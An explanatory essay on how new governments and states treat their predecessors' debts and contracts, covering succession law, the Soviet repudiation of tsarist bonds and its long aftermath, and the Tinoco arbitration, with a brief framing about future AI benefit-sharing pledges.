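# When new governments disown old promises: debt repudiation, expropriation, state succession and the fate of AI sharing pledges

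## How obligations pass from one government or state to the next

Governments borrow money, sign treaties and grant oil and mining rights, often for thirty years or longer. Few governments last that long, and some states do not either. In international law, succession is the passing of such rights and duties from one government or state to the one that replaces it. Some new rulers declared the old debts void within months of taking power, while others repaid lenders who had financed their opponents. The same problem arises for AI sharing pledges, which are promises by a firm, a founder or a state to give others part of the future gains from advanced artificial intelligence. Such a pledge may not fall due for many years, and by then a government may own the firm, or a different regime may run the state.

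### New governments and new states

In a government succession, a new government takes over the same state, whether by election or by revolution. When an Islamic republic replaced the Iranian monarchy in 1979, the state of Iran carried on, with the same territory, United Nations seat and debts. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on Succession of States in respect of State Property, Archives and Debts*, adopted in 1983, defines a state succession as one state replacing another in responsibility for a territory's international relations. For example, the Czech Republic and Slovakia replaced Czechoslovakia when it ceased to exist at the end of 1992. Sometimes a state loses a great deal of territory and still counts as the same legal person. Lawyers call it a continuator state, and the usual example is Russia after the Soviet Union broke up.

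Under the general rule of continuity, a state owes after a revolution what it owed before. William Howard Taft, the US chief justice, applied the rule as an arbitrator in 1923 to the acts of a fallen Costa Rican regime. The main legal reason for the rule is that the state is the debtor, and the cabinet or junta that signed the loan was only its agent. Lawyers also cite the maxim *pacta sunt servanda*, "agreements must be kept". Paulus (2008) writes in *The Evolution of the "Concept of Odious Debts"* that later events should in principle not affect what the parties owe each other. The practical reason is that if every new government could disown earlier debts, lenders would either refuse to lend beyond the current government's expected life or charge heavily for the risk.

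The rule has had critics for four centuries because it makes a population repay what its oppressors borrowed. In 1625 the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius held that a sovereign's contracts should lapse if they harmed the state and brought it no advantage, and that nobody need honour a usurper's contracts once the usurper had gone. Howse (2007), in *The Concept of Odious Debt in Public International Law*, traces the modern doctrine of odious debt to such ideas. Howse also observes that a political transition often raises the same difficulties whether or not the state has formally changed. That seems right, and it is a little awkward for the law, under which the peaceful division of Czechoslovakia counts as a more drastic event than the Russian revolution, a mere change of government that overturned nearly everything about how Russia was run.

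### The law of state succession

When the state itself changes, the starting point is the reverse. The new sovereign never agreed to the old obligations, so in strict logic they do not pass to it automatically. Howse gives two reasons why states found this hard to accept for debt. It would unsettle lending every time a border moved, and it would let a new state keep railways and harbours without repaying the loans that built them. States therefore developed an exception that lawyers call "maintenance" of the debt. For centuries they have negotiated the transfer of debts on this basis, cancelling part of the debt in a range of cases and all of it only rarely.

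Lawyers still disagree about whether a successor state has a duty to honor its predecessor's obligations or just usually does so. According to Paulus, lawyers from the civil-law tradition of continental Europe tend to think the successor is bound, while common lawyers are warier or reject the idea. An English court rejected it in a case that followed Britain's annexation of the South African Republic in 1900. A mining company sued the Crown for gold that, it alleged, the republic's officials had stolen. Lord Alverstone ruled that a conqueror may take on as much or as little of the conquered state's obligations as it likes, since in such a case "the only law is that of military force".

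The United Nations tried to replace this with written rules. Its International Law Commission, a body of jurists that drafts treaties for governments to consider, prepared two conventions. The *Vienna Convention on Succession of States in respect of Treaties* (1978) covers written treaties between states, and the 1983 convention covers property, archives and debts. Both give special treatment to the "newly independent state", which means a former dependent territory, in practice a colony. The term excludes states such as Slovenia, which left Yugoslavia in 1991.

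| Event | Treaties (1978) | State debts (1983) | State property (1983) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A colony becomes independent | No duty to keep any treaty; the new state may join most multilateral ones by giving notice | None pass without an agreement | Land and buildings in the territory pass, with a share of other property that the territory helped to create |
| Part of a state separates | Treaties that covered the whole state, or that part of it, continue for the new state | An equitable proportion passes | Land and buildings go with the territory; movable property follows the activity it served, and an equitable proportion of the rest passes |
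| A state dissolves | Same as for separation | Pass in equitable proportions | Same as for separation, with buildings abroad shared in equitable proportions |
| States unite | Continue, as a rule only for the territory they covered before | All pass | All passes |

The states concerned can replace nearly all of these rules by agreement. Treaties also lapse where keeping them in force would defeat their purpose or radically change the conditions for carrying them out. Boundaries are the firm exception, since a succession does not as such disturb a border fixed by treaty. Outsiders also have some protection. Under the 1978 convention, an agreement passing the old state's treaty duties to the new one does not by itself bind the other parties to those treaties. Under the 1983 convention, a succession does not as such affect the rights of creditors.

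The standard for dividing debts, an "equitable proportion", has no formula. The 1983 convention requires only that the division take account, in particular, of the property, rights and interests that pass along with the debt, so different divisions of the same debt could count as equitable. Suppose a federation owes 30 billion dollars and splits into two republics, one with twice the population of the other. If they divide the debt by population, the larger republic owes 20 billion and the smaller one 10 billion. But suppose 9 billion of the total paid for a port in the smaller republic. If that republic takes on the port's debt and the two share the rest by population, the larger republic owes 14 billion and the smaller one 16 billion.

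A bigger gap is that the 1983 convention's definition of "state debt" leaves out bonds held by private investors and loans from commercial banks, which make up much of what modern states owe. The definition covers only what a state owes to other states, international organizations and other subjects of international law.

The convention on treaties came into force on 6 November 1996. It has 23 parties, by a count of the entries in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Vienna Convention on succession of States in respect of treaties*, and none is a permanent member of the UN Security Council. The 1983 convention is still not in force. It needs fifteen ratifications or accessions and had seven parties on 27 March 2026, according to its status page at the Centre for International Law (CIL) in Singapore.

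The convention's prospects were poor from the day of the vote, which went 54 to 11 with 11 abstentions. *United Nations Conference on Succession of States in Respect of State Property* (1983) lists the United States, Britain, France, West Germany and Switzerland among the eleven against, so several leading creditor countries opposed it. One likely reason for their opposition is that the convention gave former colonies a clean slate. Howse reports an objection from earlier writers that a new state that starts with no debt has little incentive to agree to take any on.

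In *Vienna Convention on Succession of States in Respect of State Property, Archives and Debts*, an introductory note of 2009, the British diplomat and lawyer Anthony Aust blamed the drafting. He argued that the text relied so heavily on equity that it gave states no precise guidance, and that it focused on decolonization when the hard cases were the break-ups of states. The republics of the former Yugoslavia settled their debts by what Aust calls "old-fashioned horse-trading". The convention has still had some influence as a starting point for bargaining. Czechoslovakia's successors divided assets and debts roughly two to one, in line with their populations, and Aust thinks the convention's equitable principles inspired them.

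Neither convention settles who is responsible for a wrong that the old state committed, such as seizing a foreigner's factory without paying for it. The International Law Commission took up that question in 2017, with the Czech jurist Pavel Šturma as its rapporteur, and later passed it to a working group. The Commission "took note" of the group's report on 13 July 2026, and on 28 July it adopted the chapter on the subject for its own annual report, according to its *Daily Bulletin* (2026). The bulletin does not show that the Commission adopted draft articles or guidelines on the subject during the session, and there is still no treaty on it.

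### Kinds of breach and kinds of promise

Although people use "default" loosely for any failure by a state to pay, in the strict sense it is a failure to pay a debt on its terms by a government that still admits owing the money. A default often ends in a restructuring, in which creditors exchange the old debt for new claims that are smaller or fall due later. The share of present value that creditors lose is called the haircut. If they exchange claims worth 100 for claims worth 60, the haircut is 40 per cent. In a repudiation, the government declares that it owes nothing. Tomz and Wright (2013), in *Empirical Research on Sovereign Debt and Default*, point out that governments often do something in between, paying in part or late, with or without their creditors' consent.

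A state expropriates property when it takes a mine, a bank or an oilfield from its owner, with or without compensation. Nationalization is a broader term for putting a firm or a whole industry under state ownership, by purchase or seizure. A revolutionary government may repudiate debts, expropriate property and nationalize industries at the same time, but the remedies differ. A bondholder claims money due on a fixed date, while an expropriated owner must first establish what the property was worth.

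It also matters what kind of promise the old government made. Treaties are the clearest case, since states make them intending to be bound in international law. When one state lends to another, Howse notes, it can be unclear whether they meant to create an obligation under international law, private law or both. Loan contracts with private creditors usually specify a national governing law, such as that of England or New York. A concession, which is a contract that lets a company extract oil or run a railway for a period of years, tends to depend on the law of the state that granted it, which a new government can rewrite.

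A promise by a private firm binds only the firm, not a state. Diplomats and ministers may welcome or quote it, but that does not make it an obligation of their country, so a later government has nothing to inherit. If the government takes over the firm, the beneficiaries' claims depend on company law, the terms of the takeover and any contract they hold.

### Why courts rarely make states pay

A creditor whose debtor is a company can go to court and have its assets sold. When the debtor is a foreign state, the first obstacle is sovereign immunity, which limits suits against states and seizure of their property in other countries' courts. The United States in 1976 and Britain in 1978 relaxed the rule with statutes that let creditors sue over commercial dealings, including bond issues. But creditors who win a judgment may still struggle to collect. Embassies and warships cannot be seized, central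 bank reserves are mostly protected, and Tomz and Wright observe that even today creditors can find few government assets abroad to seize.

The other obstacle is the act of state doctrine, under which national courts do not judge the validity of a foreign government's official acts on its own territory. In 1960 Cuba nationalized a sugar company whose shareholders were mostly US residents, and a dispute over the proceeds of one cargo reached the US Supreme Court. In 1964 the Court declined to rule on whether the taking was valid, despite the argument that it broke international law. Congress narrowed the doctrine by statute later that year. The doctrine protects seizures better than cancelled debts, because US courts have treated a foreign government's debt payable in New York as located outside that government's territory.

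### Why states pay anyway

Economists have two standard explanations for why governments repay foreigners, and why foreigners lend to them, even though courts can do so little to enforce the debts.

Jonathan Eaton and Mark Gersovitz gave the first in 1981: a state pays so that it can borrow again. Its income goes up and down, and foreign loans help it through the bad years. In the version that Tomz and Wright set out, a government that owes an amount $b$ compares the value of repaying, $V^R$, with the value of defaulting, $V^D$, and takes the better:

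$$V(b,s)=\max\{V^R(b,s),\;V^D(s)\}$$

Here $s$ stands for the condition of the economy. Repayment costs $b$ today and keeps the country in the loan market. Default saves $b$, but the country loses a fraction of its output and cannot borrow. In each later period it has some chance of returning to the market with its old debts forgiven. Since $V^D$ does not depend on $b$, default becomes more tempting as the debt grows, and lenders know it. They pay a price of

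$$q=\frac{1-\pi}{1+r}$$

for each unit of promised repayment, where $\pi$ is the probability of default and $r$ the return they could get on a safe asset. With a safe return of 5 per cent and no risk, a promise of 100 raises about 95. With a 10 per cent chance of default it raises about 86, and the country is in effect paying interest of nearly 17 per cent.

In these equations, it doesn't matter who borrowed the money, so a new government faces the same choice as the old one unless it cares less about the future or has less need of foreign loans. When the young United States took on its wartime debts in 1790, Alexander Hamilton argued that doing so would help it borrow in the future. However, the model predicts less debt than countries actually take on. Tomz and Wright report that its simulations rarely produce debts above 10 per cent of national income, whereas the debts of 72 low- and middle-income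 countries peaked at around 40 per cent in 1987. Versions with longer loans, or in which lenders recover some of their money after a default, come closer to the actual figures.

Jeremy Bulow and Kenneth Rogoff argued in 1989 that the threat of losing credit cannot by itself support any lending to a country. If nobody stops it, a country that defaults can invest the money it would have repaid in foreign assets and draw on them in bad years, so it no longer needs its lenders. They concluded that creditors need some direct means of hurting the debtor, such as seizing its cargoes or cutting off the short-term credit that its trade depends on.

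Penalties like these waste money, so both sides have reason to bargain. Suppose sanctions would cost a country 10 billion dollars and bring its creditors 1 billion. Any payment between those two figures leaves both better off than sanctions would, and the amount depends on which side can more easily wait. The face value of the debt hardly matters once it exceeds what the threat of sanctions can extract. On this account, the normal outcome is a partial payment after long haggling, and the creditors' leverage over a new government depends on how much it trades and with whom. On either theory, a regime has little reason to pay if it expects no foreign loans for years and its trade is already under blockade.

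## Soviet Russia's cancellation of the tsarist debts, 1918

The Bolsheviks took power in Russia in November 1917 and soon faced a blockade and a closed loan market. In early 1918 they cancelled nearly all the tsars' debts, along with those of the Provisional Government, which had ruled since the last tsar abdicated in March 1917. Denza and Poulsen (2023), in *Settling Russia's Imperial and Baltic Debts*, call the quarrel that followed the longest and most complex sovereign debt dispute in history. A lawsuit over one of the bonds was still before a court in Washington in September 2026.

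### The warning of 1905 and the decree

Lenders were warned in December 1905, during an earlier revolution, when the workers' council, or soviet, of St Petersburg published a financial manifesto. The soviet urged Russians to refuse taxes and withdraw their savings, and declared that it would not allow repayment of loans that the tsar's government took out while at war with its own people. The police arrested the soviet's members the next day. In April 1906 the government still sold bonds for about 2.25 billion francs, mostly in Paris, which made it less dependent on the new parliament that was about to meet. Leon Trotsky, one of the soviet's leaders, later liked to remind people of the warning, according to *Frozen Russian Assets as a Vulture Fund Target*, an account of the debt by the Polish law firm Kancelaria Skarbiec.

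The 1905 threat covered only loans made during the struggle, but in 1918 the Bolsheviks went much further. Their cabinet adopted a draft decree on 14 January, and the Central Executive Committee, which acted as a legislature, approved the final version on 3 February. The first clause of the *Decree on Annulment of State Loans* (1918) annulled the loans of "the governments of the Russian landowners and bourgeoisie" from December 1917, so bondholders lost even that month's interest payments. The second cancelled the guarantees that those governments had given on other borrowers' loans. The third reads in full, "All foreign loans without exception are unconditionally annulled."

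For domestic holders, the terms depended on wealth. Citizens "of small means" could exchange up to 10,000 rubles of annulled domestic bonds for certificates of a new Soviet loan. Deposits in the state savings banks were safe, and co-operatives and municipalities could expect compensation. Short-term treasury notes stopped paying interest but remained legal tender. Local soviets would set up commissions to decide who counted as a person of small means and to cancel "unearned" savings, even those below 5,000 rubles, where they saw fit. The January draft had instead promised small holders a lifelong annuity equal to the interest they were losing.

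The Bolshevik newspaper *Social Democrat* defended the plan in an article that Simmers (1918) forwarded in *The Consul General at Moscow (Simmers) to the Secretary of State*. The article put interest on the foreign loans at a billion rubles a year, or about 40 rubles per Russian family. It called the moment "extremely well chosen" because the creditor countries were too exhausted by the world war to start another one to get their money back. David Francis, the American ambassador, was less sure that the decree would last. In *The Ambassador in Russia (Francis) to the Secretary of State*, he reported that it repudiated all foreign obligations "to the extent present government has power".

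The decree annulled about 60 billion rubles of debt, according to the Presidential Library's *The decree on abolition of the state loans*, a Russian historical summary. Foreigners held 16 billion and Russians 44 billion, so Russians bore nearly three quarters of the nominal loss, although part of the domestic debt was in treasury notes that stayed in circulation. In February 1918 *Pravda* reported that 7.5 billion of the foreign debt was owed to Britain, 5.5 billion to France, 1.25 billion to Germany and 0.5 billion to the United States. Leo Pasvolsky and Harold Moulton, two American economists, later put the foreign total at 13.8 billion.

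Britain was the largest creditor on paper, but most of what it was owed was war loans from the British government to Russia's, worth 500 to 600 million pounds. British citizens filed 38,000 private claims. In France the losses fell on households. French investors held about 80 per cent of Russia's foreign-owned prewar government debt, which their government had encouraged small savers to buy to strengthen an ally against Germany. French investors registered 1.6 million claims after the war, for more than 11 billion francs. Russian securities made up about 4.5 per cent of all French private wealth.

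### Why the bonds kept half their value

Investors in Paris went on paying more than half of face value for a tsarist bond after the decree, though it would have been worth almost nothing to anyone who expected the decree to stand. Oosterlinck (2004), in *Why Do Investors Still Hope?*, collected the daily Paris price of the fifty-year, 5 per cent bond of 1906 from January 1918 to December 1919. The price averaged 56 per cent of face value and never fell below 45 per cent. By comparison, a German bond in London was worth at most 20 per cent of face value during the Second World War.

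The main fall in the bond's price came before the decree. In mid-January 1918, when reports of the draft reached western Europe, the price dropped from 56 to 50.75 within a few days. It recovered by the end of the month, after the French and British governments promised to cover the coupons then due. The price did not move on 8 February, when the Bolsheviks published the decree, and it fell by less than 3 per cent in the following week. On 21 October 1919 it stood at 62.5, well above its level before the first rumours.

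Oosterlinck argues that buyers were betting on events that never happened. Economists call this a "peso problem". When a large change is possible but never comes, prices that allowed for it look wrong afterwards, even if they were reasonable at the time. Ignoring interest and delay, 55 is a fair price for a bond if the buyer sees equal chances of getting back the full 100 and getting back only 10.

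Some investors bet that the Bolsheviks would lose the civil war. In August 1918 there were at least thirty governments on the territory of the old empire. The Whites, the main anti-Bolshevik forces, promised to pay the debts because they wanted Allied weapons. The bond rose 8.7 per cent on 30 April 1918, amid rumours of a counter-revolution, and about 8 per cent over three days in October 1919, when a White army reached Orel on the way to Moscow. The Whites' promises had little effect on the price. It rose only 1.6 per cent when Admiral Kolchak, their leader in Siberia, accepted the debts in November 1918, presumably because investors already expected a White government to pay and doubted only that the Whites would win.

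The Bolsheviks also hinted that they might pay something. The bond rose 3.2 per cent in a week in March 1918, after a Petrograd newspaper called for the decree's withdrawal, and 9.2 per cent in a week that December, after a Soviet offer to discuss the debt. Later offers had almost no effect, as investors had by then noticed that no money followed.

Bondholders also hoped that states breaking away from the empire would take on part of its debt. The Treaty of Berlin of 1878 had set a precedent by assigning shares of the Ottoman debt to Bulgaria, Serbia and Montenegro. On 26 September 1918 a short-lived Ukrainian government promised advances on coupons for bonds held in Ukrainian banks, and the Paris price rose 5.3 per cent. However, the last great Allied offensive of the world war began on the same day, so the Ukrainian promise may have had little to do with the rise. Bondholders never received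 anything from Ukraine.

Finally, many French investors expected their own government to rescue them. It had helped to sell the bonds, and during the war it had advanced the money for Russia's coupons. After Mexico repudiated the loans of Maximilian, the emperor whom French troops had put on the throne, France had also repaid its citizens about half of what they had invested. This time the government covered coupons only in January and February 1918, and stopped after the Bolsheviks made a separate peace with Germany in March. That September it let holders use the coupons due between April and December to pay for up to half of their subscriptions to a French war loan, but it gave no further help.

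Oosterlinck thinks the hope of a French takeover was probably the main reason prices stayed so high, but finds that civil war news best explains the large movements of 1919. It is hard to tell how much each hope mattered, because trading nearly stopped for months at a time, news from Russia could take days or weeks to arrive, and some reactions make little sense. The bond rose after the Bolsheviks shot the tsar, and it fell 5 per cent on the day Kolchak's army captured Perm. With so many events, some of the matches between news and prices must be coincidences. The high average price is stronger evidence that investors in Paris did not think a revolutionary government's decree had settled the matter, though thin trading weakens this evidence too.

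Investors in other countries did better. Japan's government bought the bonds back from its citizens without loss, and Italy's government exchanged them for its own bonds at about half of face value. The Bolsheviks made an exception for Germany, whose army occupied much of the west of the former Russian empire. In August 1918, six months after cancelling all foreign loans "without exception", they agreed to pay German claims in a settlement worth six billion marks, and they shipped gold to Germany until its defeat that November.

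### Genoa and the counterclaims

In March 1918 Britain and France invoked the rule of continuity and declared that no authority in Russia could repudiate the debts. Even Alexander Sack, the Russian émigré who formulated the odious debt doctrine, regarded the Bolshevik default as the act of a lawless government. The Soviet foreign commissar, Georgy Chicherin, replied in 1921 that "no people is bound to pay for the chains it had borne", but in the same memorandum he offered to recognize the pre-war debts in return for economic co-operation.

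The Soviets were no more consistent about assets, disowning the tsar's debts but claiming his gold and bank balances abroad. They also made little effort to show which loans had harmed the Russian people and which had built something useful. Denza and Poulsen conclude that the Soviets used the idea of odious debt mainly as a vague bargaining tool over the seventy years of the dispute, and the record supports this.

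By the time of Chicherin's memorandum, Britain had given up its strongest means of pressure. Unemployment was high, and manufacturers wanted the Russian market back. When bondholders asked for a hard line, Prime Minister David Lloyd George told his cabinet that "the pressure from the Midlands is all the other way". The 1921 trade agreement ended the British blockade, but the Soviets accepted liability only for certain trade debts. The two governments also froze the tsarist balances at Barings, a London bank, agreeing that the Soviets would not claim them and Britain would not use them to pay creditors.

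The one serious attempt at a general settlement was the Genoa conference in the spring of 1922. The Allies wanted Russia to acknowledge its debts before it received recognition or loans, and the Soviets wanted recognition first. Britain and other Allied states had sent troops to support the Whites, some 40,000 from Britain alone, and the Soviets demanded compensation for the damage. Maxim Litvinov, the deputy foreign commissar, put Soviet claims at 125 billion gold francs and Allied claims at 65 billion. As a precedent, the Soviets cited the 15.5 million dollars that Britain had paid the United States in 1872 for damage by the *Alabama*, a British-built ship that had raided Northern trade during the American Civil War.

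Denza and Poulsen think the comparison was flawed, because Britain had formally declared itself neutral in the American war but never did so in the Russian one. Still, the Soviets had a better case than the Allies admitted. In 1924 Sir Cecil Hurst, the Foreign Office's legal adviser, warned colleagues that the intervention after Germany was clearly beaten would be hard to defend before an independent authority. The government kept this advice secret.

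Lloyd George proposed a compromise at Genoa. The Allies would cancel part of the war debts, and Russia would acknowledge its other debts but not have to pay them for ten years. Arbitrators would settle disputes over the amounts owed between governments, taking into account Russia's ability to pay and its losses in the civil war. The Soviets refused arbitration and offered former factory owners only preference for new concessions. France also disliked the proposal because haggling over the debts seemed to weaken the principle that states must pay. The conference broke up after five weeks, and follow-up talks in The Hague also failed.

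Germany instead signed the Treaty of Rapallo with Soviet Russia during the conference. Each side waived its claims, on condition that the Soviets did not satisfy similar claims from other countries, which gave Moscow a reason not to pay any of them. In 1926 German banks lent 300 million marks for Soviet purchases of German goods, with a partial guarantee from the German state. So a country that had repudiated its bonds could still get trade credit if a foreign government wanted the exports enough, although bond markets stayed largely closed to it.

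Britain's Labour government fully recognized the Soviet Union in 1924 and signed treaties that would have exchanged a loan for a settlement of private claims. The Conservatives won the next election and refused to ratify the treaties. When talks resumed in 1930, Soviet negotiators asked for details of every claim, knowing that few of the thousands of claimants still had their papers. Lena Goldfields, a mining company that had received a concession from the Soviets themselves in 1925, won an arbitration award of 13 million pounds in 1930 but settled for 3 million over twenty years. The Soviets stopped paying in 1940, after Britain refused to hand over the gold of the newly annexed Baltic states.

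### What the creditors eventually recovered

The United States did not recognize the Soviet government until November 1933. As part of the deal with President Franklin Roosevelt, Litvinov assigned to the US government the Soviet claims to Russian property in America. Much of this property had belonged to companies that the Bolsheviks had nationalized, so Washington could collect it only if American courts gave effect to the Soviet seizures.

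The Supreme Court let the United States government collect Russian assets in New York on the basis of Soviet nationalizations that the government had protested for years. *United States v. Belmont* (1937) concerned money that a Russian metal works had deposited with a New York banker before the revolution. Lower courts had rejected the government's claim because confiscation offended New York's public policy. The Supreme Court held that the president could, without the Senate's consent, make the agreement that transferred Soviet claims to the United States, and that the agreement overrode state policy. In *United States v. Pink* (1942), the Court awarded the government the remaining New York assets of a Russian insurance company, ahead of the company's foreign creditors.

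The government collected only about nine million dollars, which it paid out in 1959 to holders of Russian bonds and other claimants. According to bondholders who later sued, the payment came to about 4 per cent of what their bonds were worth. Roosevelt and Litvinov had also discussed a larger payment, which the Soviets would have made through extra interest on a new American loan, but they never agreed on the details.

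British holders waited longer. In 1949 the government drafted a bill to seize the frozen Russian and Baltic assets in London, but shelved it because the Soviets were still paying for about £40 million worth of British equipment and might have stopped paying. Ministers could not explain this in public without showing Moscow how much leverage it had, so they gave the claimants no explanation for the delay.

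Britain and the Soviet Union finally settled in July 1986. The Soviet Union let Britain distribute the tsarist assets in British banks, worth about 2 per cent of what it owed British investors and bondholders, and dropped its claim for Britain's intervention in Russia. A British minister had proposed much the same bargain in Moscow in 1939. Denza and Poulsen think the compensation was probably adequate, given that the intervention was illegal. That may be fair between the two states, but it in effect made the bondholders pay for their government's decision to intervene.

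France settled its claims after the Soviet Union dissolved. Under agreements of November 1996 and May 1997, Russia paid 400 million dollars, less than 10 per cent of the estimated value of the French claims, and neither side admitted liability. Russia also became a creditor member of the Paris Club, the group in which government creditors negotiate with debtor states. Even 10 per cent would overstate what the original investors recovered, because at 3 per cent interest, ten francs received in 1997 were worth only about one franc in 1918.

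### The claim for 225.8 billion dollars

In June 2025 a Delaware company called Noble Capital RSD sued Russia in the federal court in Washington over bonds that the tsar's government had sold to Americans in December 1916. The bonds totalled 25 million dollars, paid 5.5 per cent interest and fell due in 1921. Noble Capital asks the court to declare that Russia owes it at least 225.8 billion dollars. It also asks for the right to offset the debt against any obligations to Russia, and for a receiver to take control of Russian assets in the United States if sanctions are lifted.

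The figure depends on a clause that linked payment to gold. Gold cost 20.67 dollars an ounce in 1916 and about 3,300 when Noble Capital sued, which turns 25 million dollars into roughly 4 billion. Simple interest since 1916 would raise that to about 28 billion, and annual compounding to more than a trillion. Kancelaria Skarbiec notes that the complaint does not show how Noble Capital arrived at its figure, which lies between those two totals.

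What Noble Capital owns is also disputed. The company claimed the full 25 million dollars of bonds, as The Moscow Times reported in *U.S. Investment Fund Sues Russia Over $225Bln in Unpaid Tsarist-Era Debts*. Russia's lawyers say the suit rests on a single 1,000-dollar bond that the company bought online for about 50 dollars. The court has made no finding on this.

Russia says it owes nothing. Its lawyers said the bonds had long ago gone to the "trash can of history", as Aris (2026) reports in *Russia demands US fund withdraw $225.8bn Tsarist bond lawsuit or face dismissal*. Vladimir Kolychev, the deputy finance minister, also ruled out paying the Russian Empire's debts, according to *Russia does not intend to pay the debts of Nicholas II* (2026). On 28 January 2026 Russia asked the court to dismiss the case, mainly on grounds of sovereign immunity. The judge had published no ruling by 8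 September 2026.

Other holders of the same bonds sued the Soviet Union in 1982 and lost. The courts held that the American immunity statute of 1976 did not apply to dealings from an era when foreign states could expect complete immunity. The Supreme Court rejected that reasoning in another case in 2004, but Russia argues that the earlier judgment still binds anyone who has since acquired the bonds. Noble Capital has a reasonable point that the bonds were payable in New York, but it would still have to explain why it can sue a century after they fell due.

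Noble Capital treats the Russian Federation as a successor government, and so as the same debtor. Russia also argues that it is instead a successor state, one of fifteen that emerged from the Soviet Union, and that none of them took on the imperial debt. This argument is hard to reconcile with Russia's position as the Soviet Union's continuator, which gave it a permanent seat on the UN Security Council. Russia also paid off the Soviet Union's own foreign debts, though it can point out that the Soviet Union never accepted the tsar's.

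Even if Noble Capital wins, it might recover little. Only about $5 billion of the roughly $300 billion in frozen Russian state assets is in the United States, and in 2024 Congress authorized the president to confiscate that money for Ukraine.

Holders of old Chinese bonds have met the same obstacles. The Republic of China paid interest until 1939 and reaffirmed the debts in 1947, but the Communist government repudiated them after it took power in 1949. In 1979 American holders of 1911 Huguang Railway bonds sued China in Alabama. China ignored the case, and in 1982 the court ordered it to pay about 41 million dollars. China then sent lawyers, and in 1984 the court ruled that China was immune.

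In September 2025 a judge in Washington dismissed an 11.5 billion dollar suit that an affiliate of Noble Capital had brought over other early Chinese bonds. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Does China Have to Pay Qing Dynasty Bonds?* explains that the judge found that the real injury was non-payment, which had happened in China. The company has appealed. Under a diplomatic settlement in 1987, China paid Britain 23.5 million pounds for old claims, including those of bondholders, and could then sell new bonds in London.

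### Whether repudiation paid

The Soviet state gave up very little money. The British and American holders received money mostly from Russian assets that their own governments already controlled, and the French payment came from a later Russian government. The *Social Democrat* article was also broadly right that the creditors would not fight a war over the bonds. Allied troops did land in Russia within months, but their first purpose was to keep it in the war against Germany.

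The saving was smaller than 16 billion rubles, though, because full payment was never likely. Allied governments accepted in private that Russia could not repay much for decades, and Lloyd George's offer at Genoa would have cost the Soviets nothing for ten years. By refusing it, the Soviets avoided payments in the 1930s and later, but lost a chance of foreign loans while the country was recovering from famine and civil war.

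It is hard to judge how much the repudiation cost the Bolsheviks. Throughout the 1920s Russia's share of world trade was less than a third of what it had been in 1914, but the civil war had wrecked much of its industry, and lenders would have been wary of a government that confiscated factories even if it had kept paying interest on the tsarist bonds. Repudiation was probably a net benefit to a regime that meant to abolish private capital and expected revolutions elsewhere, at least in its early years.

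The later settlements fit the theory that states repay in order to borrow again. The Soviet Union gained access to the London capital market after the 1986 agreement, as China did after 1987, and Russia was trying to restore its credit when it paid France. But by then most of the original buyers of the bonds were dead, and the creditors' governments accepted a few cents on the dollar.

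## Costa Rica and the Tinoco arbitration, 1917–1923

In January 1922, a few months before the Soviets refused arbitration at Genoa, Costa Rica agreed to let an arbitrator decide whether it could cancel the contracts of its fallen ruler, Federico Tinoco. Britain had taken up the claims of a Canadian bank and an oil company, and the two governments chose William Howard Taft as sole arbitrator. Taft held that Tinoco's government could bind Costa Rica even though it had come to power in a coup, but he rejected both claims on grounds that meant they would have failed even if Tinoco had stayed in office. The full text of his award is in the United Nations' *Aguilar-Amory and Royal Bank of Canada claims (Great Britain v. Costa Rica)* (1923).

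### Tinoco's rule and the Law of Nullities

Tinoco was minister of war when he used the army to seize power on 27 January 1917. The president he overthrew, Alfredo González Flores, had a weak mandate because he had not been on the ballot in 1913 and Congress chose him after no candidate won a majority (Ludington, Gulati and Brophy, *Applied Legal History*, 2010). In April 1917 Tinoco won a presidential election by about 61,000 votes to 259, and in June a new constitution replaced that of 1871.

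US President Woodrow Wilson refused to recognize governments that took power by force. In February 1917 the State Department warned Americans that it would not support any claims arising from dealings with Tinoco. Britain, France and Italy followed the United States, but twenty governments recognized him, including those of Germany, Spain, Mexico and Brazil. Baker (1965), in *Woodrow Wilson's Use of the Non-Recognition Policy in Costa Rica*, describes how Wilson kept this policy against the advice of his secretary of state, and even after Tinoco had declared war on Germany. The policy worsened an economic crisis that had begun when the world war cut off Costa Rica's European trade. As his position weakened, Tinoco enlarged the secret police and restricted the newspapers.

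In May 1919 the exile Julio Acosta led a rebel force across the border from Nicaragua, and riots broke out in June. On 10 August someone killed Tinoco's brother Joaquín in a street in the capital, San José. Two days later Federico Tinoco resigned and fled to Jamaica. He later lived in Paris until his death in 1931, according to 1914-1918-online's *Tinoco Granados, Federico* (2014). Under American pressure, his chosen successor soon gave way to a provisional president, and Acosta won the election in December 1919.

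The provisional government stopped the courts from hearing claims against the state, including a suit the Royal Bank of Canada had already filed. On 21 August 1920 Congress passed the Law of Nullities over the president's veto. It annulled every contract the executive had made with private persons between 27 January 1917 and 2 September 1919, whether or not the legislature had approved it. It also annulled a June 1919 decree authorizing 15 million colones in new banknotes. The law was much narrower than the Bolshevik decree, since it covered only one regime's acts over 31 months and did not affect older debts.

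### Why Tinoco could bind the state

Costa Rica first argued that Tinoco had never led a government under international law. Taft started from the rule of continuity, so he had to decide whether the regime counted as one of Costa Rica's governments. His test was effective control. He asked whether the regime did the ordinary work of a government, whether people throughout the country recognized its authority, and whether any rival claimed to govern in its place.

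Taft found on the evidence that Tinoco's government had passed this test. The courts sat, Congress legislated, and for more than two years no other government operated in Costa Rica. He quoted a committee of the restored government that wanted Tinoco indicted but conceded that when Tinoco won the 1917 election, "sad to relate, the country applauded!"

Taft understated the unrest of those years a little. He found no revolutionary disorder for two full years, but the University of Central Arkansas' chronology *Costa Rica (1913-present)* records a rebellion that began in February 1918 and ended a month later, when soldiers killed its leader, Rogelio Fernández Güell, and five others near the border with Panama. So small a revolt would probably not have changed the result. However, Costa Rica also argued more generally that Tinoco's opponents could not have removed him by ballot or organized an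 armed force inside the country. Taft replied that it did not matter what had enabled Tinoco to govern peaceably. He mentioned the people's acquiescence several times, but he was evidently willing to infer it from the lack of serious resistance.

Costa Rica also relied on the refusal of the leading powers to recognize Tinoco. Taft treated recognition as evidence of control, so a refusal counted against a regime when other states refused because it did not really govern. But Wilson had refused because of how Tinoco took power, which was little evidence of whether Tinoco was in charge, and Taft thought the same was probably true of Wilson's allies.

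Tinoco's violation of the 1871 constitution did not help Costa Rica's case either. Taft wrote that it was "a contradiction in terms" to demand that a revolutionary government obey the constitution it had overthrown. If international law required this, no revolution could produce a government able to bind the state.

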